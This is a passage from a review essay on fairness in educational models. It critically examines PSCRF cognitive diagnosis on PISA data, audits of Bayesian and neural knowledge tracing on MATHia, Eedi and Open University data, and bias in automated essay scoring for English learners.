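| PSCRF, L_ce and L_cons | 0.0088 | 0.8016 |
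| PSCRF, all four losses | 0.0051 | 0.8022 |
| PSCRF without L_cls | 0.0137 | 0.8057 |
| PSCRF without L_rev | 0.0112 | 0.8022 |
| PSCRF without L_cons | 0.0609 | 0.8092 |

With L_ce alone, the model already performs the causal subtraction, but the gap is 0.0545, not much smaller than when IRT receives status as an input. Adding L_cons lowers the gap to 0.0088 and achieves 93 percent of the full method's reduction. Without L_cons, the other three losses and the subtraction leave a gap of 0.0609. Almost all the gain in fairness therefore depends on L_cons. The half of L_cons that acts on the final estimate is an ordinary demographic parity penalty. When the researchers kept only that half, the gap was 0.0132 and the AUC was 0.8021.

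Removing L_cls, the loss meant to preserve useful information, raised the AUC from 0.8022 to 0.8057 and widened the gap. In this experiment, then, L_cls acted like another fairness term, narrowing the gap but lowering accuracy somewhat. The difference in AUC comes from one model in one country and could partly be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what the method's rationale implies.

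### Whether PSCRF preserves diagnostic signal

The main evidence for the claim is that PSCRF had a higher AUC than the untreated model in 13 of the 16 pairings. All three exceptions involved MIRT.

But PSCRF uses the attribute and the untreated models do not, so a fairer comparison is with the same models given the attribute as an ordinary input. PSCRF had a lower AUC than these models in 12 of the 16 pairings. With IRT in Australia and the status index, for example, the AUC was 0.7979 without status, 0.8080 with it as an ordinary input and 0.8022 with PSCRF. PSCRF therefore gained 0.004 over the untreated model but fell 0.006 short of the model given status, losing more than half of what status had added.

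PSCRF's results are less favourable on accuracy than on AUC. It was more accurate than the untreated model in only 9 of the 16 pairings. For MIRT in Brazil with the status index, accuracy fell from 72.8 to 72.1 percent.

PSCRF beat the model given the attribute in four pairings, three with NCD and one with KaNCD. With NCD in Australia, PSCRF's AUC was 0.7997, compared with 0.7911 for the model given the attribute. Both versions had the status index, so status alone cannot explain the difference. PSCRF also adds network layers and trains on four sets of predictions at once, and these changes may simply make NCD a better model.

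The best evidence for PSCRF is the degree of agreement. With NCD in Australia and the status index, PSCRF raised it from 0.625 to 0.704, while giving the model status raised it only to 0.638. PSCRF had the higher agreement in six of the eight pairings with neural models. It therefore seems to rank students on individual concepts better than NCD does. With RCD, a model based on a graph of related concepts, PSCRF raised agreement only from 0.621 to 0.633, while giving the model status raised it to 0.674.

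The study has no baseline that would show whether the causal part helps. Such a baseline would give status to an ordinary diagnosis model, keep PSCRF's extra layers and add only a fairness penalty. The closest comparison is the version with L_ce and L_cons, whose AUC is within 0.001 of the full method's.

PSCRF nevertheless produced small gaps. Its gap was smaller than the penalty's in 13 pairings, equal in one and larger in two. The smallest gaps should not be taken literally, because chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.003 in the Australian test data and 0.006 in the Brazilian if the three groups were equally large and had identical true rates. The gap of 0.0029 for NCD in Australia is therefore not a detectable difference.

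Sometimes the method equalised the rates for the most and least advantaged groups but not for the middle group. With IRT and father's education in Australia, the most and least advantaged groups' rates were only 0.15 points apart, yet the gap was 0.0162. If both figures are right, the middle group's rate differed from the other two by about 3.4 points.

### What equal averages do to calibration

Zhang and colleagues also compare actual and predicted results by family wealth. The overall averages show that the students in this comparison are the Australian ones. All figures are percentages.

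| | Poor | Average | Wealthy | Wealthy minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers actually correct | 47.36 | 54.48 | 64.34 | 16.98 |
| NCD | 51.40 | 58.61 | 67.89 | 16.49 |
| NCD with PSCRF | 55.45 | 57.98 | 61.55 | 6.10 |
| KaNCD | 47.78 | 55.89 | 66.43 | 18.65 |
| KaNCD with PSCRF | 52.86 | 55.81 | 62.71 | 9.85 |

They take the untreated models' figures as a sign that these models overestimate advantaged students. The table does not support this for NCD, whose predictions are too high for both groups, by 4.0 points for poor students and 3.5 for wealthy ones. The predicted difference between the groups is therefore slightly smaller than the real one. KaNCD does exaggerate the difference, but only by 1.7 points.

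PSCRF reduces the gap NCD predicts between wealthy and poor students to about a third of the real gap. The predictions are 8.1 points too high for poor students and 2.8 points too low for wealthy ones. If the figures are average probabilities, as the paper labels them, the model is no longer calibrated by group. Among students with the same prediction, poor students would on average answer fewer questions correctly than wealthy ones. A platform that used the predictions to decide when a student could move on would move poor students on too early.

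The figures may instead be the share of answers that the model labelled correct. NCD's overall figure is above the real one in Australia (59.1 against 55.2 percent) and below it in Brazil (32.9 against 38.9 percent), a pattern that a cutoff of 0.5 tends to produce. If the figures are these shares, the table doesn't measure calibration directly, but a calibrated model would still be unlikely to label such similar shares correct in groups whose real results differ by 17 points.

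The shift does not show in accuracy either, because the models already made so many errors that PSCRF could bring the groups' averages together without adding many more.

An equal-opportunity gap can exist even when a model is perfectly calibrated and makes no improper use of status. Suppose a model gives every answer either a 70 or a 30 percent chance of being correct, and these probabilities are accurate in both groups. The higher prediction applies to 40 percent of poor students' answers and 70 percent of wealthy students'. Then 46 percent of poor students' answers are correct, and 58 percent of wealthy students'. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the model predicts success for 28 of every 46 correct answers by poor students (61 percent) and 49 of every 58 by wealthy students (84 percent). To close this gap, it would have to predict success for some poor students' answers that have a 30 percent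 chance of being correct, or predict failure for some wealthy students' answers that have a 70 percent chance. The gaps in the untreated PISA models therefore do not prove that those models used status as a shortcut.

A method can also close the gap mainly by making predictions worse for the advantaged group. The study reports an F2 score for disadvantaged students, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. For IRT on the Australian data, with students grouped by the status index, PSCRF eliminated an 8-point difference in recall between advantaged and disadvantaged students, but the disadvantaged students' F2 score barely changed, from 0.735 to 0.734. If their recall had risen by several points, the score would probably have risen too, so most of the change seems to have come from recognising fewer of the advantaged students' correct answers. Zhang and colleagues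 note that PSCRF does not reduce underestimation, and suspect that other sensitive attributes are responsible.

The study presents the F2 score as a measure of how well a model identifies high achievers from disadvantaged backgrounds. However, the score is calculated over answers rather than students, and it favors models that predict too many correct answers. A model that predicted a correct answer every time for poor Australian students would have a precision of 0.474, a recall of 1 and an F2 score of 0.82. This model could not distinguish high achievers from other students, yet no method in the study scored as high for students with low status.

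### Household features and the status index

The distinction between illegitimate and useful information depends on which household features U_f has to predict. For the status index, Zhang and colleagues chose five features that they describe as strongly correlated with status but not sensitive, and as directly helping students develop their abilities.

The procedure did not test that contribution. It ranked questions from the PISA background questionnaire by their correlation with the sensitive attribute and took the highest-ranked ones, in effect selecting the strongest proxies available.

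The problem goes further for the status index, because the features are part of the index. PISA calculates it from the parents' education, the parents' occupations and the family's home possessions. *The measure of socio-economic status in PISA* (2020), a review of how the index works, reports that these three components have always had nearly equal weights. In 2015, PISA measured home possessions with 25 items in three questions, and all five features came from those questions. OECD's *Technical notes on analyses in this report* confirm that home possessions include books and describe them as a proxy for family wealth. Geske's slides list each item.

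| Feature | Correlation with the status index | Counts towards home possessions | Also counts towards PISA's separate family wealth index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 books at home | 0.42 | Yes | No |
| More than one tablet | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Internet connection | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
| Computer for schoolwork | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| E-book readers | 0.27 | Yes | Yes |

PSCRF therefore tries to remove the status index from U_f while requiring U_f to encode five of the items PISA uses to calculate that index. These aims conflict, because even if U_f encoded only whether a home had more than 100 books, it would still have a correlation of 0.42 with the index.

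An internet connection was also one of the better indicators of how much a family owned. PISA's statistical model estimates how sharply each item separates families with many possessions from those with few, and in 2015 this value was 2.45 for an internet connection and 0.59 for books to help with schoolwork. According to the same review of the index, an internet connection has gone from a sign of high income to a basic resource, with access rising especially steeply in poorer countries. A feature that a developer approves for one country or year may therefore indicate something else in another.

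Father's education is not part of home possessions, so the selection was less circular for that attribute, but the chosen features were odder. Besides books and tablets, they included works of art, classic literature, and books on art, music or design. Their correlations with father's education were only 0.14 to 0.17, and it is hard to see how having works of art at home helps a student answer science questions. When researchers used the classic literature item to measure family wealth, it also worked differently in most participating countries.

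### Whether books at home are evidence of knowledge

Even if books help children learn, that alone is not a reason to use them in a diagnosis. The statistical model behind PISA assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on proficiency and the properties of the question. Under this assumption, if we knew a student's proficiency exactly, neither the number of books at home nor any other demographic characteristic would help us predict the answers.

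But we never know it exactly. PISA combines the two sources of information in this way:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{answers, background}) \;\propto\; P(\text{answers} \mid \theta)\; P(\theta \mid \text{background})$$

The background sets an expectation, and the answers correct it. The more answers there are, the less the expectation matters.

Suppose average proficiency is 0.25 among students with more than 100 books at home and −0.25 among the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Two students, one from each group, give exactly the same answers to the same questions. If each answer provides a typical amount of information (0.2 in the units of item response theory), the best estimates for the two students differ by

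$$\frac{0.5}{1 + 0.2\,n}$$

where n is the number of answers. After 5 answers, the difference is 0.25. After 20 answers, roughly what the models in the study had for each student, it is 0.10, which changes the predicted chance of success on a question of matching difficulty by about 2.5 points. After 80 answers, it is 0.03.

So books do carry information about what a student knows, and a model that uses them will be a little more accurate on average when answers are scarce. This may be one reason the models' AUC rose when they were given status. But the same calculation would apply to family income, or to any other characteristic on which the groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation, whether or not it causes learning. The case for accepting books and rejecting wealth therefore has to be a moral one, and it is weak if the purpose is diagnosis, since two students who have done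 the same work would get different estimates because of what their families own.

PISA avoids this problem because it does not report on individuals. It uses background answers to estimate how proficiency is distributed in populations and groups within them, and the method works well for that purpose. The OECD says the test cannot reliably measure individual students in a single subject, and that tests designed for individuals commonly have more than 70 questions. That makes PISA a convenient benchmark for diagnosis models but a poor guide to how a school should use them. A school that wants a more accurate estimate can ask the student more questions.

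Household information has better uses that don't require changing the estimate of what a student has learned. A platform could use it to help choose a new student's first exercise, since a wrong guess is easy to correct after a few answers. A school can also use it to find students who have no computer for homework and lend them one.

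## Knowledge tracing: more accurate models, larger gaps and mitigation that failed

The diagnosis models in the PISA study had about 20 answers per student. Learning platforms collect many more, and knowledge tracing models use each new answer to update their prediction of the next one. Some group differences in accuracy remain even with this much data on each student. Studies of older, simpler models found small gaps overall and large ones on some skills. When Dang and colleagues audited four neural networks in 2026, the most accurate one had the largest gap between disadvantaged pupils and others, and neither reweighting nor adversarial training narrowed it.

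### Mastery decisions from the wrong model of learning

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) dates from the 1990s and is still the most common method in tutoring systems. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. Each skill has four probabilities: that a student knows it at the start (L₀), that a student who doesn't know it learns it from one exercise (T), that such a student guesses the right answer (G), and that a student who knows the skill slips and answers wrongly (S). After a correct answer, the model updates L, its probability that the student knows the skill:

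$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)\,G}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = L' + (1-L')\,T$$

The first step allows for a lucky guess, and the second adds the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise. Once L passes a threshold, typically 0.95, the system counts the skill as mastered and ends practice on it.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated students who learn at different speeds. Slow learners had a 5 percent chance of learning the skill from each exercise, fast learners had a 30 percent chance, and the two groups were otherwise identical. A single BKT model trained on data from both groups estimated this chance at about 10 percent. When the simulation used this model to decide who could stop practising, 5.5 percent of slow learners moved on without having learned the skill, compared with 0.3 percent of fast learners.

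For example, when a student answers the first four exercises correctly, the shared model gives a 97 percent probability that the student knows the skill, so practice ends. With the correct parameters, the probability would be 99 percent for a fast learner but only 84 percent for a slow one, whose early correct answers are more likely to be guesses.

The shared model was still much fairer than giving everyone the same number of exercises. To get an equally small gap that way, a school would have to assign about 46 unnecessary exercises per student, compared with about 5 under the model. Separate models for slow and fast learners nearly closed the gap: 3.0 percent of slow learners and 2.0 percent of fast learners moved on too early.

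Separate models did not help when the theory of learning was wrong. In a second simulation, students improved gradually with each exercise instead of suddenly acquiring the skill:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta + \gamma i)}}$$

Here θ is the student's starting ability, i is the number of exercises so far, and γ is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. BKT could fit these data only with a slip probability of 0.41, meaning that students who "know" the skill get about two in five exercises wrong. When BKT classified the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49 percent chance of answering the next exercise correctly and fast learners had a 60 percent chance. With a separate BKT model for each group, the figures were 45 and 56 percent, so the gap remained and both groups stopped even earlier.

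When the gradual model was used to trace these students instead, both groups reached about 96 percent. It also worked for students who learned suddenly, though the slow learners among them did about 19 unnecessary exercises each, twice as many as the fast learners. These results come from simulations, and real demographic groups overlap in how fast they learn. But the results show that giving a model each student's group cannot correct a wrong assumption about how students learn.

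### Small gaps overall, large gaps on some skills

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) tested BKT on 5,856 students in one school district in the north-eastern United States. The students used MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutoring program. The AUC was 0.782 overall, 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the rest. It was 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for other students. The largest difference between racial groups was 0.017, but one of those two groups had only 14 students.

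These results are reassuring about MATHia in that district, but they may not hold elsewhere. Carnegie Learning has spent more than two decades adjusting the exercises so that BKT predicts the answers well, and Zambrano and colleagues point out that the students were all in one school system. The study also used only AUC, which would not show whether a model consistently overestimated one group.

Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) did look at the average predictions in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*. They studied 8,549 MATHia students over two school years and compared "emerging readers", the quarter with the lowest estimated reading ability, with the rest. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct and the percentage BKT predicted.

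| School year | Emerging readers: actual | Emerging readers: predicted | Other students: actual | Other students: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| 2022–23 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 74.8 | 73.3 |

In both years the model overestimated emerging readers and underestimated the others, as in Doroudi and Brunskill's first simulation. Stinar and colleagues describe the model as slightly biased towards predicting lower knowledge for emerging readers, because its predictions for them are lower, but these students' actual results are lower still. If the overestimates affect decisions about mastery, emerging readers will get too little practice.

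The predicted gap was 1 point for geometric transformations, 18 for identifying units and 26 for applying exponents. On 36 of the 50 most common skills, the model predicted lower success for emerging readers. The study doesn't give the actual gap for each skill, so some of these predicted differences may be correct. The reading estimate is also imperfect because it is based on students' errors and requests for help in an introductory MATHia unit, and these can reflect more than reading.

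Reweighting changed almost nothing. For exponents, the predicted gap stayed at 26 points and the AUC at 0.771. Stinar and colleagues say this is because the method aims to balance the whole dataset, where the gap was already small. BKT also has only four parameters to adjust for each skill, and it gives two students with the same answers the same prediction, whatever the weights.

They propose treating reading as a separate skill in exercises that require it. A wrong answer to a wordy problem would then lower the estimates of both the student's reading and mathematics skills, and the system could respond with simpler wording. The model would still record that the student is struggling, but would attribute the difficulty to the right cause. Neither reweighting nor hiding the student's reading level can do this.

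### Four neural networks on Eedi

Dang and colleagues used two datasets. The larger has 15.9 million answers that 118,971 pupils gave to multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi, a British learning platform. The other has about 167,000 assessment results from 19,822 Open University students. They trained models on 70 percent of the students in each dataset, used 10 percent to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 20 percent.

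The comparison covered four kinds of network. DKT processes a student's answers in order and carries forward a summary of them. DKVMN stores separate information about different concepts. SAKT calculates which earlier answers are most relevant to the next question. AKT does this too, but gives less weight to older answers and estimates each question's difficulty. The other three identify a question only by the skill it covers.

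These results on Eedi compare pupils eligible for free school meals or extra funding for disadvantage with those who were not. The brackets show the 95 percent interval for ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves.

| Model | AUC, all pupils | ABROCA | AUC for disadvantaged pupils minus AUC for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 (0.013–0.025) | −0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 (0.012–0.025) | −0.018 |
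| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 (0.012–0.025) | −0.018 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 (0.016–0.030) | −0.023 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, although it can inflate ABROCA. The comparison covers nearly 1.2 million answers from 1,702 disadvantaged pupils and 5,085 others. Dang and colleagues shuffled the pupils' group labels 200 times for each model, and no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. The ABROCA values also match the differences in AUC, so the curves hardly cross and the models rank answers less well for disadvantaged pupils at nearly every threshold.

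AKT's gap can differ from those of the other models even though their intervals overlap, because all four models were tested on the same pupils. Dang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of these pupils and compared the models within each sample. AKT's ABROCA was larger than DKT's by 0.005, with an interval of 0.0025 to 0.0068. Training each model three times from different starting points gave nearly the same values.

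A gap of 0.02 is still small. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from pupils in the same group, the model ranks the pair wrongly about 2 percentage points more often when the pupils are disadvantaged. The gap is about as large as the biggest racial difference in the MATHia study, which Zambrano and colleagues called modest. We can be much more certain of the Eedi gap, but it is no more serious for the individual pupil.

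As with BKT, some skills had larger gaps. Across 195 skills with enough data, AKT's median ABROCA was 0.029, compared with 0.018 when the labels were shuffled. The highest was 0.122, though the highest of 195 noisy values usually exaggerates the true gap. After correction for the number of tests, 39 skills had a significant gap. Dang and colleagues treat 39 as an upper limit because here they shuffled individual answers, which ignores the similarity between answers from the same pupil.

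About 71 percent of Eedi pupils have no record of whether they are disadvantaged. Those with a record have answered more questions and got more of them wrong, so the gap may differ for the rest.

### Why question difficulty adds accuracy and widens the gap

Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan (2020), in *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing*, designed AKT to solve a practical problem. Platforms have thousands of questions, many of which few students have answered. Earlier models therefore treated all questions on a concept as the same question, so ½ + ¼ and ³⁄₇ − ²⁄₅ would get the same prediction. AKT represents question q on concept k by a list of numbers:

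$$x_q = c_k + \mu_q\, d_k$$

This is the formula given in *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2024), with simpler symbols. The list c_k represents the concept, the list d_k represents how questions on that concept vary, and the single number μ_q is the question's difficulty. Eedi has 27,613 questions on 296 concepts. If each list has 128 numbers, a separate list for every question would require about 3.5 million numbers, while AKT's formula requires about 103,000.

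Dang and colleagues retrained AKT without the difficulty values and changed nothing else. Its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766, about the same as DKT's, and its ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018. Both the extra accuracy and the extra gap therefore came from the difficulty values. The Open University data fit this explanation. Each of the 188 assessments there counts as its own skill, so the difficulty values give AKT no information that the other models lack. AKT was no more accurate than the other models, and its gender gap was about the same.

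The experiment doesn't explain why including difficulty improves predictions more for one group. Dang and colleagues suggest that the values may partly reflect which questions different groups get, but did not test this. Disadvantaged pupils may get questions of more similar difficulty. Suppose two groups each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and half of each group's questions are easy and half are hard. Group A answers 80 percent of the easy questions and 40 percent of the hard ones correctly, while group B answers 70 and 50 percent correctly. A model without information about the questions has an AUC of 0.5 in both groups. Given these exact success rates, its AUC rises to 0.71 in group A and 0.60 in group B.

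The new information has improved the predictions for both groups and opened a gap of 0.10, although every probability is correct. If this is what happened on Eedi, the extra gap is not evidence that AKT misjudges disadvantaged pupils. Comparing the groups on the same questions would help to test this, as would checking whether predicted probabilities match actual results in each group. The difficulty values also made predictions better for pupils under 13 than for those aged 16 or over, and the age gap nearly vanished without them. Younger pupils presumably meet different questions, so this fits the explanation that the gaps come from which questions each group sees.

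AKT almost certainly predicts disadvantaged pupils' answers better than DKT does, since the AUC for all pupils rose by about 4 points and the gap widened by only half a point. Dang and colleagues nonetheless write that disadvantaged groups "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy. One of their suggestions for a platform that fails an audit is to return to an earlier model. On Eedi, that would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for everyone, including disadvantaged pupils.

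### Open University results depend on the pass mark

Dang and colleagues had to choose the mark at which a test submission in the Open University data would count as a correct answer. About 96 percent of submissions reach the official pass mark of 40, so they used a threshold of 70 for the main analysis. At that threshold, the ABROCA for gender was 0.015 to 0.019, and predictions were less accurate for women. The gender gap was significant for all four models, and for three of them after correction for the 44 tests in the audit. They detected no gap between students from more and less deprived areas.

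The gender gap was 0.007 to 0.014 with a mark of 60 and was not significant for any model. With a mark of 40, it was 0.032 to 0.039 and significant before correction. The deprivation gap was the same size and also significant before correction. The same records can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on the mark used.

The results at a mark of 40 are the least reliable estimates of how large the gaps are. They depend on only about 1,100 failures, and Borchers and Baker found that ABROCA is inflated most when one outcome is rare. Yet a university may care most about predicting failure. The gender gap at 70 is better supported but could still be specific to that mark, since there is no clear gap at 60. An auditor should choose the mark that corresponds to a real decision, such as whom to offer extra tuition, before looking at the gaps.

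### Reweighting and adversarial training

Dang and colleagues retrained every network with reweighting and with an adversary (weight λ = 1). The table shows ABROCA for two of the networks, with AUC in brackets.

| Data and groups | Model | Standard training | Reweighting | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, disadvantage | DKT | 0.018 (0.765) | 0.018 (0.764) | 0.018 (0.759) |
| Eedi, disadvantage | AKT | 0.023 (0.807) | 0.023 (0.806) | 0.023 (0.800) |
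| Open University, gender | DKT | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| Open University, gender | AKT | 0.019 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) | 0.004 (0.711) |

DKVMN and SAKT gave similar results to DKT. On Eedi, the adversary lowered AUC by 0.4 to 0.7 points and left the gap unchanged. ABROCA fell by a large amount only for AKT on the Open University data, where the model lost nearly 13 points of AUC. The fall in ABROCA was not statistically significant, because the weaker model's ROC curves were noisier.

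Dang and colleagues also tried λ = 0.1 and 0.3 on the Open University data, and neither made a clear difference. They conclude that no setting is useful, but they tested nothing between 0.3 and 1. AKT's accuracy collapsed at λ = 1, though that may also have been a single failed training run.

Reweighting had little chance of working on Eedi, because the weights are close to 1. Disadvantaged pupils have a success rate of 52.9 percent, so their correct answers get a weight of about 1.11 and their wrong answers 0.88. Other pupils have a success rate of 60.0 percent, and their weights are 0.97 and 1.04. Changes this small hardly affect a network trained on millions of answers. Reweighting is also meant to break the link between group and success, not to improve the ranking of answers within a group.

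The adversary ended up predicting gender no better than chance, which proves little by itself. At λ = 0.1 it did better than chance with DKT and SAKT, which shows that the code worked. With AKT it stayed at chance even at λ = 0.1, so there may have been little gender information to remove.

### Why hiding the group need not equalise accuracy

A representation with no information about group can still support better predictions for one group than for another. Suppose it records only whether each pupil has learned a skill, and half the pupils in each group have learned it. In group A, pupils who have learned the skill answer 90 percent of questions correctly, and those who haven't answer 20 percent correctly. In group B, where more pupils guess or work in noisy rooms, the figures are 80 and 30 percent. An adversary cannot infer a pupil's group from this representation, because the skill is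 equally common in both groups. But a model that predicts correct answers from pupils who have learned the skill and wrong answers from the rest is 85 percent accurate in group A and 75 percent accurate in group B.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from a model that is too simple or otherwise unsuited to the group. Variance comes from limited training data. They prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it is given more information or has extra bias or variance. In the example, equalising accuracy without new information requires making predictions for group A worse.

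More training data from a group reduces variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Reducing noise requires new kinds of information, such as how long a pupil took to answer, which could help to identify guesses. Chen and colleagues recommend looking for such improvements before constraining a model.

Dang and colleagues think unequal noise and unequal coverage are plausible causes of the remaining gap on Eedi. Unequal coverage probably explains little of it. Disadvantaged pupils in the test data averaged 148 answers each, compared with 180 for other pupils. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026), which also studied Eedi, found that DKT's AUC rose from 0.711 with 25 earlier answers to 0.740 with 50, but only to 0.746 with 100. Most pupils in both groups therefore probably have enough answers that a few dozen more would make little difference. Unequal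 noise is a more likely cause, but neither study measured it.

The audit tested only two methods, so its negative result does not rule out other kinds of mitigation. In the PISA comparison, a penalty on the measured gap worked better than an adversary, so a developer could try a penalty on the difference in AUC. Dang and colleagues suggest group-specific thresholds, which are also untested. These could equalise true positive rates but would leave ABROCA unchanged, because a new threshold only selects a different point on the same ROC curve.

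### Overestimates that ABROCA cannot detect

ABROCA also misses errors that shift all of a group's predictions equally, which matters for decisions about mastery. If a model lowered its predictions for every disadvantaged pupil by ten percentage points, their answers would stay in the same order and ABROCA would not change, but these pupils would have to practise for longer before the platform let them move on. A uniform overestimate would let them move on too early. An audit of ranking therefore needs a separate check on average predictions.

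Hounzinhin and colleagues compared DKT's predictions with pupils' actual success rates, using each Eedi pupil's first 26 answers. Disadvantaged pupils' actual success rate was 8.2 percentage points lower than that of other pupils, but the model predicted a gap of only 4.8 points. If its predictions are right on average for all pupils together, it overestimates disadvantaged pupils' success rate by about 2.5 points and underestimates other pupils' by about 0.9. The yes-or-no predictions in Dang and colleagues' audit exaggerated the gap, which can happen when probabilities are converted to yes or no at a cutoff of 0.5.

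Hounzinhin and colleagues then tried to remove the predicted gap in four ways. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so an increase means worse predictions.

| Method | Predicted gap that remained | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Erase group information from the network's internal representation | 61% | 0.008 |
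| Erase it separately for each skill of the next question | 43% | 0.010 |
| Retrain with a penalty on the gap | 3% | 0.022 |
| Correct the final predictions | 3% | 0.021 |

Erasing information from the representation left much of the gap in place because the network also uses the skill of the next question, and the groups practise different skills. The penalty and the correction almost closed the predicted gap, but the penalty lowered AUC by 0.096 and the correction by 0.077. In the audit's Eedi results, by comparison, reweighting and the adversary lowered AUC by at most 0.007.

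For the best possible predictor, Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that removing the gap in average predictions must increase the mean squared error by at least

$$\frac{p_0\,p_1\,\Delta^2}{R^2}$$

p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the data, Δ is the predicted gap, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. On Eedi, 25.8 percent of pupils with a known status are disadvantaged. If the gap is 0.048 and R² is, for example, 0.02, the minimum loss of accuracy is about 0.022, close to the measured loss.

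Closing a gap of a given size reduces accuracy more when the inputs reveal less about which group a pupil belongs to. If the inputs do not identify disadvantaged pupils, the model has to change its predictions for every pupil whose record looks slightly more typical of one group, instead of raising them only for disadvantaged pupils. Those records differ mainly in how much the pupils know, so removing the gap also removes much of what the model has learned about individual pupils.

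Making average predictions equal would also harm the disadvantaged pupils it was meant to protect. On the same assumption as before, it would overestimate them by about 6 points, so they would get less help and stop practising too soon.

A longer record of pupils' answers improves the predictions without this harm. In one of the splits that Hounzinhin and colleagues tested, the actual gap was 10.0 points. The model predicted a gap of 6.3 points from 25 earlier answers and 8.7 points from 50, so with the longer record it came closer to estimating disadvantaged pupils' full need for help.

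## Essay scoring for second-language writers

A knowledge tracing model can update its estimate of a student after each new answer, but an essay scorer often has only one text. The features that show how well a student writes, such as missing articles, a narrow vocabulary and unusual sentence structures, can also reveal the student's first language. Whether a model should use them depends on what the test is meant to measure.

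Grammatical errors shouldn't lower a score on a science test unless they make the answer impossible to understand, because grammar isn't part of the construct, meaning the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose two students explain why a metal spoon in hot soup feels hot. One writes, "Heat is go from soup to spoon because metal is good for conduct the heat." The other writes, "The spoon becomes hot because metal naturally generates warmth whenever it touches a liquid." In a science test, the first answer deserves full marks and the second deserves none. In an English test, the second is clearly better because grammar is part of the construct.

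| Feature of the text | English test | Argument test | Science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in articles and verb forms | Relevant | Only if they obscure the meaning | Only if they obscure the meaning |
| Wide vocabulary | Relevant | Mostly irrelevant | Only scientific terms matter |
| Complex sentences | Relevant | Only if they clarify the reasoning | Mostly irrelevant |
| Good reasons and evidence | Partly relevant | Relevant | Relevant if they are scientifically correct |

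An adversary that hides a writer's first language would push a model to ignore article errors in all three tests, including the English test.

Many real essay scores combine language and argument in a single number. Several of the studies below use PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Trained raters gave each essay one score from 1 to 6, using a rubric that covers vocabulary, sentence structure and grammar as well as the argument. If an English learner gets a 3, the score doesn't show how much the student's language lowered it.

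### Nine scoring models on American school essays

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models on 20,626 of these essays, covering 12 topics. Five models were trained on essays about the same topic as the test essays. The other four were trained only on essays about other topics, as a school's model would have to be when the school sets a new question. The simplest models were support vector machines (SVMs), which calculate a score from features such as the number of grammar errors and the average sentence length. The most accurate was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned on scored essays.

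The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the number of topics on which a model's errors (machine score minus human score) differed significantly between English learners and other students, before and after accounting for the human score.

| Model | Trained on | Average QWK | Topics with a difference | Topics with a difference at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (three layers) | Same topic | 0.811 | 0 | 1 |
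| CNN-LSTM network with attention | Same topic | 0.789 | 0 | 1 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM network | Same topic | 0.739 | 7 | 1 |
| SVM, all features | Same topic | 0.733 | 2 | 1 |
| SVM, general features | Other topics | 0.744 | 3 | 0 |
| TDNN network | Other topics | 0.450 | 3 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues recommended the SVM with general features for new topics, describing it as both accurate and fair. They based this mainly on results by economic status, where its errors differed between groups on only one topic. Its errors differed between English learners and other students on three topics.

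A zero in the table is weak evidence of fairness. On nine of the 12 topics, English learners wrote only about 30 to 120 of the essays, too few to detect a modest difference. On the topic with the most English learners, about 600, BERT's average error did not differ significantly between them and other students. Among essays with the same human score, however, the error did differ significantly, and being an English learner explained 6.4 percent of the variation in BERT's errors.

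Even a perfect scorer would produce this pattern if human ratings contain random error, for the same reason that a noisy test overpredicts the performance of a group with lower average ability. Suppose English learners' essays are one standard deviation lower in quality on average, and the raters' error variance is a quarter of the variance in quality. A perfect scorer would then give learners' essays scores 0.2 standard deviations below those of other essays with the same human score. On the topic with 600 English learners, this gap would explain about 3 percent of the variation in the scorer's errors. Rating error may therefore account for part of BERT's 6.4 percent.

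*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) cites this comparison as evidence that adversarial debiasing substantially lowers agreement with human scores. However, Yang and colleagues tested no debiasing methods and left mitigation to future research.

### Whether a language model guesses the writer's background

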